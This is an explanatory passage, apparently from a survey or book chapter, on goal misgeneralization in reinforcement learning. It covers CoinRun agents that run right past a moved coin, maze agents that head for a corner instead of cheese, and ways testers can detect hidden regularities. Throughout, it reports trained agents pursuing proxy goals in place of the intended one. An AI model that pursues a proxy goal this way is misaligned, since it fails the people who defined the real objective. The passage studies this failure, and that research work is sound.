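They also looked at what the agent did in individual levels. In one, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. In another, it stayed on the left because monsters blocked the way. In that level, an agent that Armstrong and colleagues had trained to pursue the coin jumped straight to it, since the monsters no longer matter once the agent has the coin. These examples support their reading, although a few chosen levels can't show how the agent behaves on average.

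### Making the coin invisible

A better control keeps the same agent but makes the coin invisible. The coin still gives a reward on contact, but the agent can only touch it by accident. The success rate in this condition, $p_{\text{inv}}$, measures how often that particular agent, with all its skills at avoiding obstacles, reaches the coin by accident. If the agent does just as well when it can see the coin, seeing the coin isn't helping it.

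Shah and colleagues ran this control as part of a replication. They changed CoinRun so they could set the range of positions where the coin appears, and trained an agent with the coin in its default position at the end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent typically ignored it and went on to the end, as in the original experiment. They then made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward was nearly identical. They concluded that the agent got its reward by running into the coin at random on its way to the end.

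Each of these averages comes from 1,000 episodes. If the agent succeeds about half the time and the two conditions use different levels, the difference between the two success rates has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. The control therefore rules out a strong attraction to the coin, but it could miss one large enough to explain all of Armstrong and colleagues' gap. Playing the same levels with and without a visible coin, or playing many more levels, would give a more precise answer.

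Accidental contacts also lower the count of levels in which the agent passes the coin and reaches the end. Suppose an agent always heads for the wall, dies or gets stuck in 5% of levels, and touches the coin by accident in 55%. It passes the coin and reaches the end in only 40% of levels, although it was pursuing the wrong goal in all of them. The count also falls if the agent dies more often. A tester therefore needs to report deaths and accidental contacts along with the count.

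Different groups' figures are also hard to compare. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the results of Langosco and colleagues. A member of the Langosco group confirmed to them that the two groups had used different baselines.

*Understanding RL Vision* notes that the character always approaches the coin from the left in ordinary levels, so coins never appear in the left half of the image. An agent that has passed the coin and reached the far wall therefore sees an arrangement that never occurred in training, and it has never had a reason to go back for anything. Its failure to turn around may be partly a failure of perception or skill.

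Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that the agent could learn to achieve it with a little more training. The clearest evidence about an agent's goal comes from levels in which the coin is still ahead and within easy reach, but the agent doesn't change course to get it.

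### Two versions of the game

The team also announced its results on LessWrong, an online forum where Koch posts as jbkjr. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) describes an attempt to see how the network treats the coin internally, using the agent and tools that Hilton and colleagues had published. Seeing the coin appeared to raise that agent's estimate of success in ordinary levels, but generally not in levels where the coin had been moved.

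Jacob Hilton replied in the comments that CoinRun has two slightly different versions. The original paints two small squares in the top left-hand corner of each image, and their shades of grey show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The Procgen version leaves them out. The published agent had trained on the original version, while the levels with a moved coin were based on the Procgen version. The new images therefore differed from the agent's training images in more ways than jbkjr and Langosco may have realized.

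The missing squares could well affect the result. The agent has no memory and sees one image at a time, so it relies on the squares to tell how fast it is moving. The network feature that responds to coins also responds strongly to the horizontal-speed square when it is white. A white square means the character is moving right at full speed. Because the squares disappeared when the coin moved, either change could have altered the critic's response to the coin. Hilton pointed out that weights were available for agents trained on both versions, so the team could have checked this by repeating the analysis with the matching agent.

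The behavioural result doesn't have this problem, because the squares were absent in both training and testing. Koch and colleagues trained their own agents on the Procgen version and tested them on a modification of it. Hilton accepted that result, writing that there was no doubt the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

### Did the fixed coin spoil the benchmark?

Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun to measure how well an agent's skills carry over to new layouts. The fixed coin did not invalidate that measurement, because the coin is in the same place in training and unseen levels, so knowing its position gives an agent no special advantage on the training levels. The obstacles do change, which is why agents trained on only 100 levels did much worse on unseen ones, even though they could rely on the coin's position as much as agents trained on 16,000 levels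 could.

Results from CoinRun-Platforms, a variant in the same paper, support this defence. Its generator scatters several coins at random across the platforms of a larger level, and the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps to find them all. The agent earns 1 point for each coin and another 9 for collecting them all. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels but only 2.2 on unseen ones. With 102,400 training levels, both averages were about 13.8. So agents overfit when trained on few levels and stop overfitting when trained on enough of them, whether or not the coins have a fixed position.

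The designers kept CoinRun simple so that existing algorithms could learn to play it almost perfectly, and a network without memory could do so in 256 million time steps. For CoinRun-Platforms, they added memory to the network and trained for 2 billion steps, and the agents were still improving. Training on unlimited levels took about 6 billion steps to level off. The fixed coin is only one of several differences between the two games, but agents in CoinRun don't have to search for the coin because it is always in the same direction.

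Cobbe and colleagues write that, with enough levels and training, their algorithms learn a near-optimal policy for all CoinRun levels. The later experiments don't contradict this, because they used levels from a modified generator.

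## Why does an agent learn the regularity instead of the goal?

An agent earns reward only for what it does in the training levels. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in all of those levels, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either goal. The agent's behaviour in a level where the goals diverge is a by-product of how its network happened to solve the training levels. Something other than the reward must therefore explain why CoinRun agents run to the far wall and ignore a moved coin.

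Abdel Sadek and colleagues give an exact condition. For a true goal $R$ and a proxy goal $\tilde{R}$, a level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy goal optimally. The condition only runs one way. Suppose the true goal is a piece of cheese and the proxy goal is the corner of the maze. If the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, an agent heading for the corner gets it on the way. The level then gives no signal against heading for the corner, even though the cheese is somewhere else.

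From this, a designer can work out when an agent could learn the wrong goal, but not whether it will. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave the second question out of their model. Langosco and colleagues think the answer depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

### Three candidate biases

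Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxy goals that are easier to learn than the true goal because the proxies depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

The case for simplicity seems strong in CoinRun, since an agent can run right without recognizing a coin. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, suggests that training is more likely to find a simpler goal because encoding it takes fewer of the network's parameters and leaves more of them free to vary. In a space of three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves only a line, and a training algorithm moving through the space is more likely to hit the surface. The post presents this as a guess and reports no experiments.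 One commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

A third possible explanation, which fits the commenter's suggestion, is that the agent finds the regularity easily while exploring. A CoinRun policy trained with masked observations still collects the coin in about half of the levels. An agent can therefore earn plenty of reward by moving right before it learns what a coin looks like, and after that, recognizing the coin may add little. CoinRun can't separate this explanation from simplicity, because running right is both simple and easy to discover.

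In their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues introduced the regularities themselves, whereas the one in CoinRun came from the game's designers. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often generators contain such regularities, but they help show which ones agents learn.

### Simpler features

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner. The agent still had to find its way through a new maze each time, so learning to head for the corner only spared it from learning to locate the cheese. Agents kept some of this habit even when the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner, so the bias can persist despite some contrary reward.

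In another maze, the agent could see both the true goal and the proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The obvious explanation is that colour is a simpler feature than shape, since it is directly present in the pixels.

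Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this reading is mostly wrong. They first noticed that shrinking the picture to the agent's 64×64-pixel input made line objects invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this flaw in the test and used small mazes without dead ends. The first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

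The experimenters then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

The explanation lies in how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green channel, and both work equally well in training. The choice affects what it can detect later:

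| Choice offered | Agent that relies on the red channel | Agent that relies on the green channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red line or yellow gem | Detects both, and the line has the familiar shape | Detects only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both, and the line has the familiar shape |

Agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line on plain black backgrounds. An agent's choice in that test explained about 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line, so channels account for much of the behaviour but not all. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

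In larger experiments, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object with a fixed colour and shape in 8×8 mazes, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects in 276 combinations. On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the particular colour and shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

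Brown and Young fitted a small model to these choices. Let $\phi_g$ be a list of zeros and ones that marks the colour and shape of the training goal, and let $\phi_o$ do the same for some other object. A matrix $A$, estimated from the agents' behaviour, measures how much training on one feature raises the value of another. If an agent starts out indifferent and trains fully on the goal, the model gives the other object a value of

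$$v(o) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi_o^\top A\,\phi_g}{\phi_g^\top A\,\phi_g},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. For the training goal itself, the fraction equals 1 whatever $A$ is. Training therefore fixes the total value of the goal, and $A$ determines how that total divides between colour and shape. With Brown and Young's estimates for $A$, an agent trained on a red cross gives 67% of the value to the shape and 33% to the colour. For a red diamond, the shape gets only 44%.

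The same model covers agents that train on one goal and then another. It makes the smallest change to its internal variables that gives the new goal its full value, so the old goal keeps much of its value. If the new goal is the same colour as the old one, it already has some value, and the agent learns less about its shape. Brown and Young observed both effects in their agents. A version of the model fitted only to agents trained on one goal predicted the choices of agents trained on two with about half the error of uniform guessing.

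These results support the idea that networks favour some features, but which features are simple depends on the network and the images. Black, for example, had the least influence of any feature, probably because the maze walls were also black. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Because the seed mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, Brown and Young's averages across many agents are more reliable than the result for any single agent.

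### More frequent feedback

In the maze with keys and chests, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys kept collecting keys they didn't need when keys were plentiful. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, partly because keys provide more frequent feedback than chests.

Only opening a chest earns reward, but an agent can't open more chests than it has collected keys. It therefore picks up keys at least as often as it earns reward, and probably more often if it is unskilled. Once the critic has learned that holding a key usually leads to reward, its estimate of future reward should jump when the agent picks one up. PPO then makes the moves that led to the key more likely, much as if the key had earned a reward. The experiment did not measure this, but it follows from how PPO works.

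But the scarcity of keys may be enough to explain the result. With two chests for every key, an agent hardly ever loses anything by going for a key, so it never learns in training when to stop collecting them. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping keys scarce and varying how long the agent has to carry one before it finds a chest.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a similar failure with a different cause. In an earlier experiment on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Its reward function was a trained model that gave reward for reaching promising positions as well as for real success. A better reward function would have fixed this, but in the maze with keys and chests, the reward function was already correct.

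### The actor and the critic disagree

PPO trains both an actor and a critic, and Langosco and colleagues tested whether the two had learned the same proxy goal in their CoinRun agent. They measured the critic's value estimate on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

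That does not hold for every CoinRun critic. Hilton and colleagues had earlier examined an agent trained on the original version of the game, and coins usually raised its critic's estimate.

To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there, or turn back after passing through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The actor's behaviour therefore fits the goal "move right", even though the critic's estimates fit the goal "get to the wall".

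The actor and critic can disagree because the critic influences the actor only during training, in levels where moving right and getting to the wall are the same thing. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic. An actor could therefore learn a proxy goal even from a critic that had learned the true one. The two disagreed here even though they share image-processing layers.

Even the actor alone may not have a single goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5×5 region. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and often went to the corner in the others. They used three distances, including the distance between the cheese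 and the corner, to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it, so seeing cheese nearby seems to draw the agent towards it.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of mazes. The move changed in 11% of mazes when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. In some mazes, they could redirect the agent to a chosen spot by changing one of 32,768 activation values.

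A network that often ignores the cheese can still represent the cheese's location and use that information in some mazes. Anyone who says what goal an agent learned has to specify whether they mean the actor or the critic, and in which levels. "Move right" describes what the CoinRun actor did in the levels that Langosco and colleagues tried.

### Habits that agents create themselves

All of these regularities came from the generator, but an agent can also create one through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to walk to the goal of the same colour. The signal then disappears, so the agent should remember it. But once the agent has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it can work out the right goal from its position and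 no longer needs to remember the signal.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, then tested them with a patch of ice that slid them from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal, although they could have reached the same positions in the original maze by a different route.

Their definition compares two situations. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state $s$ that the agent's network takes into account. A policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

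$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if a similar inequality holds for what happens next. The left-hand side is the reward when the agent arrives by following its own policy. On the right, $\mathrm{do}$ means that an experimenter sets the features in $\Phi(s)$ directly and considers every state that shares them, including states the policy never visits. In the example, $\Phi(s)$ is the agent's position. An agent that follows its usual path to the green goal always earns +1. If an experimenter puts it there, it may earn +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

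More varied experience helps an agent learn the goal. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experiences, passed the test with ice when the store held 100,000 experiences. It did worse with 10,000, because the store soon contained little except experiences of the agent's latest habit. PPO agents also did well in this maze when random actions replaced 20% of their own, but the same kind of noise was not enough in another task.

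*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) traces PPO's weakness partly to a common implementation detail. In one task, an agent starts near one end of a corridor, collects a key there and then opens a door at the other end. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 without it. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it reaches the door, so an agent can easily learn to rely on its position and ignore whether it has the key.

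PPO normally learns from advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. If the critic's estimate depends only on position and the agent nearly always has the key, going for the door with the key has an advantage of almost 0, and going for it without the key has an advantage of almost −1. The rare mistake therefore has a much larger effect on the network than each routine success. But most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch, which removes this benefit. In Suau's experiments, agents trained on advantages without rescaling did well even when the test forced them off their usual paths. The experiments covered only three small grid worlds, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex games.

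Exploration and reweighting can help only if the informative situation sometimes occurs. An agent exploring the corridor will occasionally reach the door without the key, but an agent in CoinRun will never find a coin in the middle of a level, however much it explores.

### Is "goal" the right word?

An agent that presses right and jumps over obstacles may only be reacting to what is on the screen, not pursuing anything. If so, calling the far wall its "goal" attributes a purpose to the agent that it doesn't have.

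Langosco and colleagues answer with a statistical test adapted from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. The test compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, which is the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. Under one explanation, the system is an agent that tries to maximize some reward function $R$. Under the other, it is a device $d$, a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions. Averaging over all the candidates of each kind gives two mixtures,

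$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d),$$

where each $\eta$ is a prior, the weight given to each candidate in advance. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the system is an agent is $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)/(p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau))$. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment together with $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

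They tried the test on paths in a 20×20 grid. When the path led straight to where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of at least 99.99% that it came from an agent. When the path wandered at random until it happened to meet a memorized route, the probability was about 7%. The test therefore separated a wrong goal from a lack of skill, as intended. But the experimenters had scripted these paths, and they did not apply the test to their CoinRun or maze networks. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose.

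The result also depends on which devices the test includes. The devices in the grid could respond only to the cell in front of them and their own last move, so walking to a distant square had no compact description as a device. In the original experiments by Orseau and colleagues, one system turned whenever it met a wall, and the test classified it as a device. "Run right and jump over obstacles" is a similar rule, so a test that included it among the devices might well classify the CoinRun agent as a device too.

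An agent that only reacts to its current input can still have a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead. Describing it fully as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because both descriptions of it are about equally simple. They accept that whether a system counts as having a goal depends on the observer's prior knowledge.

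*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a network's internals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a different measure, which compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other, but someone still has to choose the two ways. The other half of the definition is also vague. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never define "low" reward, which matters in CoinRun because an agent can collect more than half of the moved coins by accident.

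Koch and colleagues, following Dennett, offer a more practical defence of the word "goal", which is that it helps to predict behaviour. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had held back. Leaving out near-ties, they predicted the right choice in about 90% of cases. Training did not require the agents' choices to be that consistent, since each stage rewarded them for reaching only one kind of object. The evidence for CoinRun is weaker, and "it runs right" predicts the agent's path about as well as any statement about what it is trying to reach.

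## How can a tester detect a regularity nobody has noticed?

The experimenters who moved CoinRun's coin already knew that it was always in the same place, but someone testing a new generator doesn't know what to move. The tester can reasonably start with tests that take little effort and don't require a guess about the regularity, and save the more laborious ones until they suspect a particular regularity.

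### Blind baselines

The Procgen Benchmark comes with a blind baseline for every game, the policy with masked observations that sets the bottom of its scoring scale. Cobbe and colleagues describe that policy's score as "trivially achievable". These are the blind scores for six games with a maximum of 10:

| Game | Goal | Blind score, hard setting | Blind score, easy setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
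| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | 5 | 5 |
| Maze | Cheese in a maze | 4 | 5 |
| Heist | Gem behind coloured locks | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ninja | Mushroom at the end of the level | 2 | 3.5 |
| Leaper | Finish line beyond roads and rivers | 1.5 | 3 |
| Jumper | Carrot somewhere in an open world | 1 | 3 |

A blind agent's high score on CoinRun could have prompted someone to ask how it finds the coin. But a high blind score doesn't prove that there is a regularity. Procgen's mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25, and an agent wandering at random will often reach the cheese in the small ones. A regularity can also exist when the blind score is low. Ninja's mushroom always lies at the end of the level, much like CoinRun's coin, but the blind agent rarely gets there because it has to cross narrow ledges and avoid bombs.

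If the trained blind agent scores well above an agent that presses buttons at random, it has learned something about the generator. The tester can also train an agent with only one thing hidden, and should be concerned if it does nearly as well without information the task is meant to test. For example, a CoinRun agent trained without ever seeing the coin should score almost as well as one that sees it, because running right is enough. The invisible-coin control described earlier tests the agent and not the generator, because it hides the coin only after training.

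The inputs left to a blind agent also affect which regularities it can exploit. Procgen's standard network has no memory, so with its observations masked it can only draw from the same random mix of actions at every step. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained blind teams on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of 14 battles in which each agent controls one unit. Each battle always had the same units and starting positions. Each agent received only its own identity number and the current time step, so it could learn at most a timed script.

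At least one blind team learned a good policy in ten of the 14 battles. In several of those ten, the blind team won as often as one that could see. In one battle, blind agents trained with one algorithm learned nothing, while those trained with another did well. A single blind agent's failure may therefore reflect the training method.

Ellis and colleagues then built a new version that draws the teams and starting positions at random, and their blind agents could not learn a good policy on any map. That rules out a timed script, but not every regularity. In some of the new battles, the enemy's starting positions mirror the team's own, so an agent that sees its allies could work out where the enemy is, which a fully blind agent can't do. Hiding only the enemy's positions would show how much this helps.

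Blind baselines have also exposed problems in tasks that combine language and movement. In embodied question answering, an agent must move through a simulated house to answer a question such as "What color is the car?" In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand and colleagues (2018) tested methods that answered the questions without seeing the house. The simplest method found the same or most similar question in the training set and gave its most common answer. It was right 48.45% of the time. Published agents that navigated the house scored between 38.74% and 53.58%, depending on the method and how far from the object they started.

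The dataset's creators had already removed the questions with the most predictable answers. But all but six test questions also appeared in the training set, and their answers were still unevenly distributed. Always giving the most common answer scored only 17.15%, so most of the advantage came from learning what cars and sofas tend to look like in this dataset. A model shown the view from an ideal route to the object scored only about 56%, which leaves little room for navigation to improve the score.

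Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) also concluded in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* that answer accuracy is not enough as a measure. The blind agent answers well, but its navigation is no better than random. A benchmark can separate answering ability from navigation ability by also measuring how much closer the agent gets to the object.

These agents were blind throughout training. Blacking out a finished agent's screen is a poor substitute for training it blind, because the agent has never seen a black screen and may fail for that reason alone. It is a fairer test for ready-made models, though it only measures what they can guess. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution Cycles* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on household tasks in simulated homes. The best one completed 50.5% of the tasks in one simulator and 35.1% in the other. With every image replaced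 by a black one, completion fell to almost zero. The models can't complete the tasks by guessing from the instructions, but a model trained on these tasks might still learn regularities in them.

Repeating a blind test helps to separate luck from a real shortcut, which would tend to solve the same tasks on each attempt. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning with 522 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them. Over three blind attempts, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. Guessing could produce much the same pattern. If 85 tasks each had a 40% chance of a lucky answer, about 67 would be passed at least once and five or six every time.

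### One-rule scripts

A tester can write several short scripts, which need no training, that each follow one rule, such as always heading in one direction, approaching the nearest object or following the left wall. Each script plays about a thousand levels. In the binary tree maze, the rule "go north if open, otherwise east" would score 100%, showing that the maze doesn't test planning.

To find rules worth trying, the tester can record where the generator put everything in a few thousand levels, then fit a simple model that predicts the goal's position from the rest of the level. If it predicts much better than chance, the goal's position depends on something else in the level, and the tester can turn that relation into a script. This method can reveal a relation between two objects even when both their positions vary widely, as those of the coin and the end wall do in CoinRun.

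If a one-rule script scores about as well as the trained agent, the agent's score is not evidence of the intended ability. Similar scores don't show that the agent follows the rule, but succeeding and failing in the same levels as the script is better evidence that it does. Even if every script fails, the generator may still have a regularity that the tester didn't think of.

A tester can also use a simple script to find out which skills a test requires. Jestel and colleagues compared their trained robot policies with a simple controller that plans a route on a map, then steers towards a point half a metre ahead at a fixed speed. At 1 metre per second, the controller reached the goal on 96.8% of maps, compared with 90.2% for a trained policy that received no planned route. At 2 metres per second, it reached the goal on only 24.9%, because it couldn't slow down for tight passages. So a robot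 that has a route and drives slowly needs little else to do well on these maps. Trained policies that received the route succeeded on about 98% or 99% of maps, with a top speed of 3 metres per second.

### Changing one thing at a time

Once a tester suspects that an agent is exploiting some property of the levels, the most direct test is to change that property in a level, leave the rest alone, and compare the agent's behaviour in the two versions. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind.

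Many generators make this hard. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 21 build at least part of each level from a random seed. They argue that a tester who controls only the seed cannot measure generalization along a specific factor "without significant effort". The tester has to label the finished levels or modify the generator to expose the choices it makes, and setting those choices is often more work than reading them. Kirk and colleagues recommend that the program generate enough detail for variety while the researcher controls the factors of interest. For example, the 3D game Obstacle Tower generates its layouts and lets the researcher set its visual features.

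That advice helps with factors the designer has thought of, but a regularity nobody has noticed is unlikely to have its own setting. A designer who never considered moving the coin would not have written an option for it. The tester should therefore also read the code that places objects and treat every fixed number, position and order as something to vary.

Relations between factors need the same treatment. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent trained with varying friction while gravity stays at 1, and with varying gravity while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses values the agent has seen separately but never together. In CoinRun, the coin's distance from the start and the length of the level always vary together. Putting the coin halfway along a long level breaks this link, while the coin's distance from the start can still be one the agent has often seen.

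Modifying a generator to move the coin can change other parts of the level too. Many generators take all their random numbers from one sequence, so an extra draw for the coin's position changes every later draw. Editing the finished level is safer than running a modified generator with the same seed. The tester also has to check that the edited level is still solvable and about as hard as the original.

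An edit is concerning if it leaves the task just as easy but the agent's success rate falls sharply, or if it moves the goal and the agent takes the same route as before. A null result can mislead, because an agent that can use either of two clues may behave the same when only one is removed. Testing pairs of edits would reveal this, but with 20 factors there are 190 pairs to test.

### Levels from elsewhere

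A tester who doesn't suspect a particular regularity can test the agent on levels from a different generator or from human designers. These levels will probably have different regularities, so one test can expose several dependencies. Jestel and colleagues showed how much the choice of generator matters. The table gives the percentage of maps on which each robot policy reached its goal, averaged over three training runs, each tested on 1,000 maps.

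| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Irregular corridors | Tile-based maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Irregular corridors | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tile-based maps | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The way an agent fails can point to the regularity. The policy trained on scattered obstacles collided in 96.7% of the mazes, mostly because it drove straight at the goal. On the maps it trained on, this approach works with small detours because the obstacles never form long walls. On a real robot in a maze-like room, the policy drove straight into the dividing wall. The policy trained on all four kinds of map does about as well on each kind as the policy trained only on that kind.

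Jestel and colleagues also tested giving the agent information it may be unable to work out for itself. When they added a planned route to the observations of a policy trained on all four kinds of map, its success rate in mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%. The policy had therefore failed mostly because it couldn't find the way, not because it ignored the goal.

Justesen and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2018, using five human-designed levels for each of four games. The *Frogger* agent described earlier won none of its human-designed levels, but an agent for *Solarfox*, a gem-collecting game, did much better, earning between 45% and 76% of the maximum score on the human-designed levels and about 63% on difficult generated ones. The *Solarfox* result comes from a single training run. In *Boulderdash*, a digging game, the agent earned about 28% of the maximum on generated levels and 10%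 to 20% on the human-designed ones.

They also plotted 1,000 generated levels per game alongside the human-designed ones, placing similar levels close together. The plot did not predict which agents would fail. Four of the five human-designed *Frogger* levels lay near a cluster of generated levels, but the agent won none of them. All the human-designed *Boulderdash* levels lay far from the generated ones, yet the agent scored some points there. A human-designed level can resemble the generated ones overall but differ in a way that matters to the agent.

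A large drop in performance on borrowed levels, compared with an agent trained on both sources, is a reason to look for the cause by making one edit at a time. Finding no drop is weaker evidence that the agent isn't exploiting a regularity, because the two sources may share one. In *Frogger*, the goal is always at the top of the screen, which Justesen and colleagues suspect makes navigation easier to learn. Human designers also follow conventions, such as putting the prize at the end of a platform game's level.

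Testers also usually have few human-designed levels. Playing five levels 120 times each gives precise scores for those five, but little evidence of how the agent would do on a sixth.

### Looking inside the network

The most laborious approach is to examine what the network responds to. Hilton and colleagues studied a CoinRun agent that failed only about one level in 200. They applied attribution to a middle layer of the network and compressed the results into a few directions, each a weighted combination of the layer's channels. Then they looked at the images that activated each direction most strongly. Some directions responded to coins, some to buzzsaws, and others to moving enemies.

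To check these labels, they edited the network. If $v$ is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any activity pattern that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They built this matrix into the weights of the next layer, so that the rest of the network no longer received the buzzsaw signal. They then tested each version on 10,000 levels.

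| Version of the agent | Levels failed because of a buzzsaw | Levels failed because of an enemy moving left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% |

Each edit mainly damaged the ability it was meant to damage, which is good evidence that the labels are right. But neither edit made the agent completely blind to its target. When the experimenters made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The buzzsaw edit increased these failures by only about 39% as much as invisibility did, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

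The published edits covered buzzsaws and enemies but not coins. A direction that responds to coins shows that the network can detect them, not that the agent seeks them. The attribution measured effects on the critic's estimate, and the critic doesn't choose actions once training is over. Even if the actor also uses the signal, it might only treat a coin as a sign that the level is nearly over. In ordinary levels, the coin's effect is also hard to separate from that of the long wall near it. At one point, the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because of a curved yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall.

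The tester could get better evidence by removing the coin direction and watching what the agent does when a coin lies ahead, slightly off its usual path. If the agent was seeking coins, it should now turn towards them less often. Success in ordinary levels would be a poor measure, because an agent that can't see coins still gets them by running right.

Hilton and colleagues think that CoinRun requires little visual ability and that an agent can solve it with simple visual shortcuts, such as recognizing small configurations of pixels. These shortcuts work on the game's own images but behave unpredictably on others. The coin detector may therefore respond to a few yellowish pixels in the right arrangement rather than to a coin. This would be a regularity in how the game draws its objects, not where it puts them, so moving the coin wouldn't reveal it.

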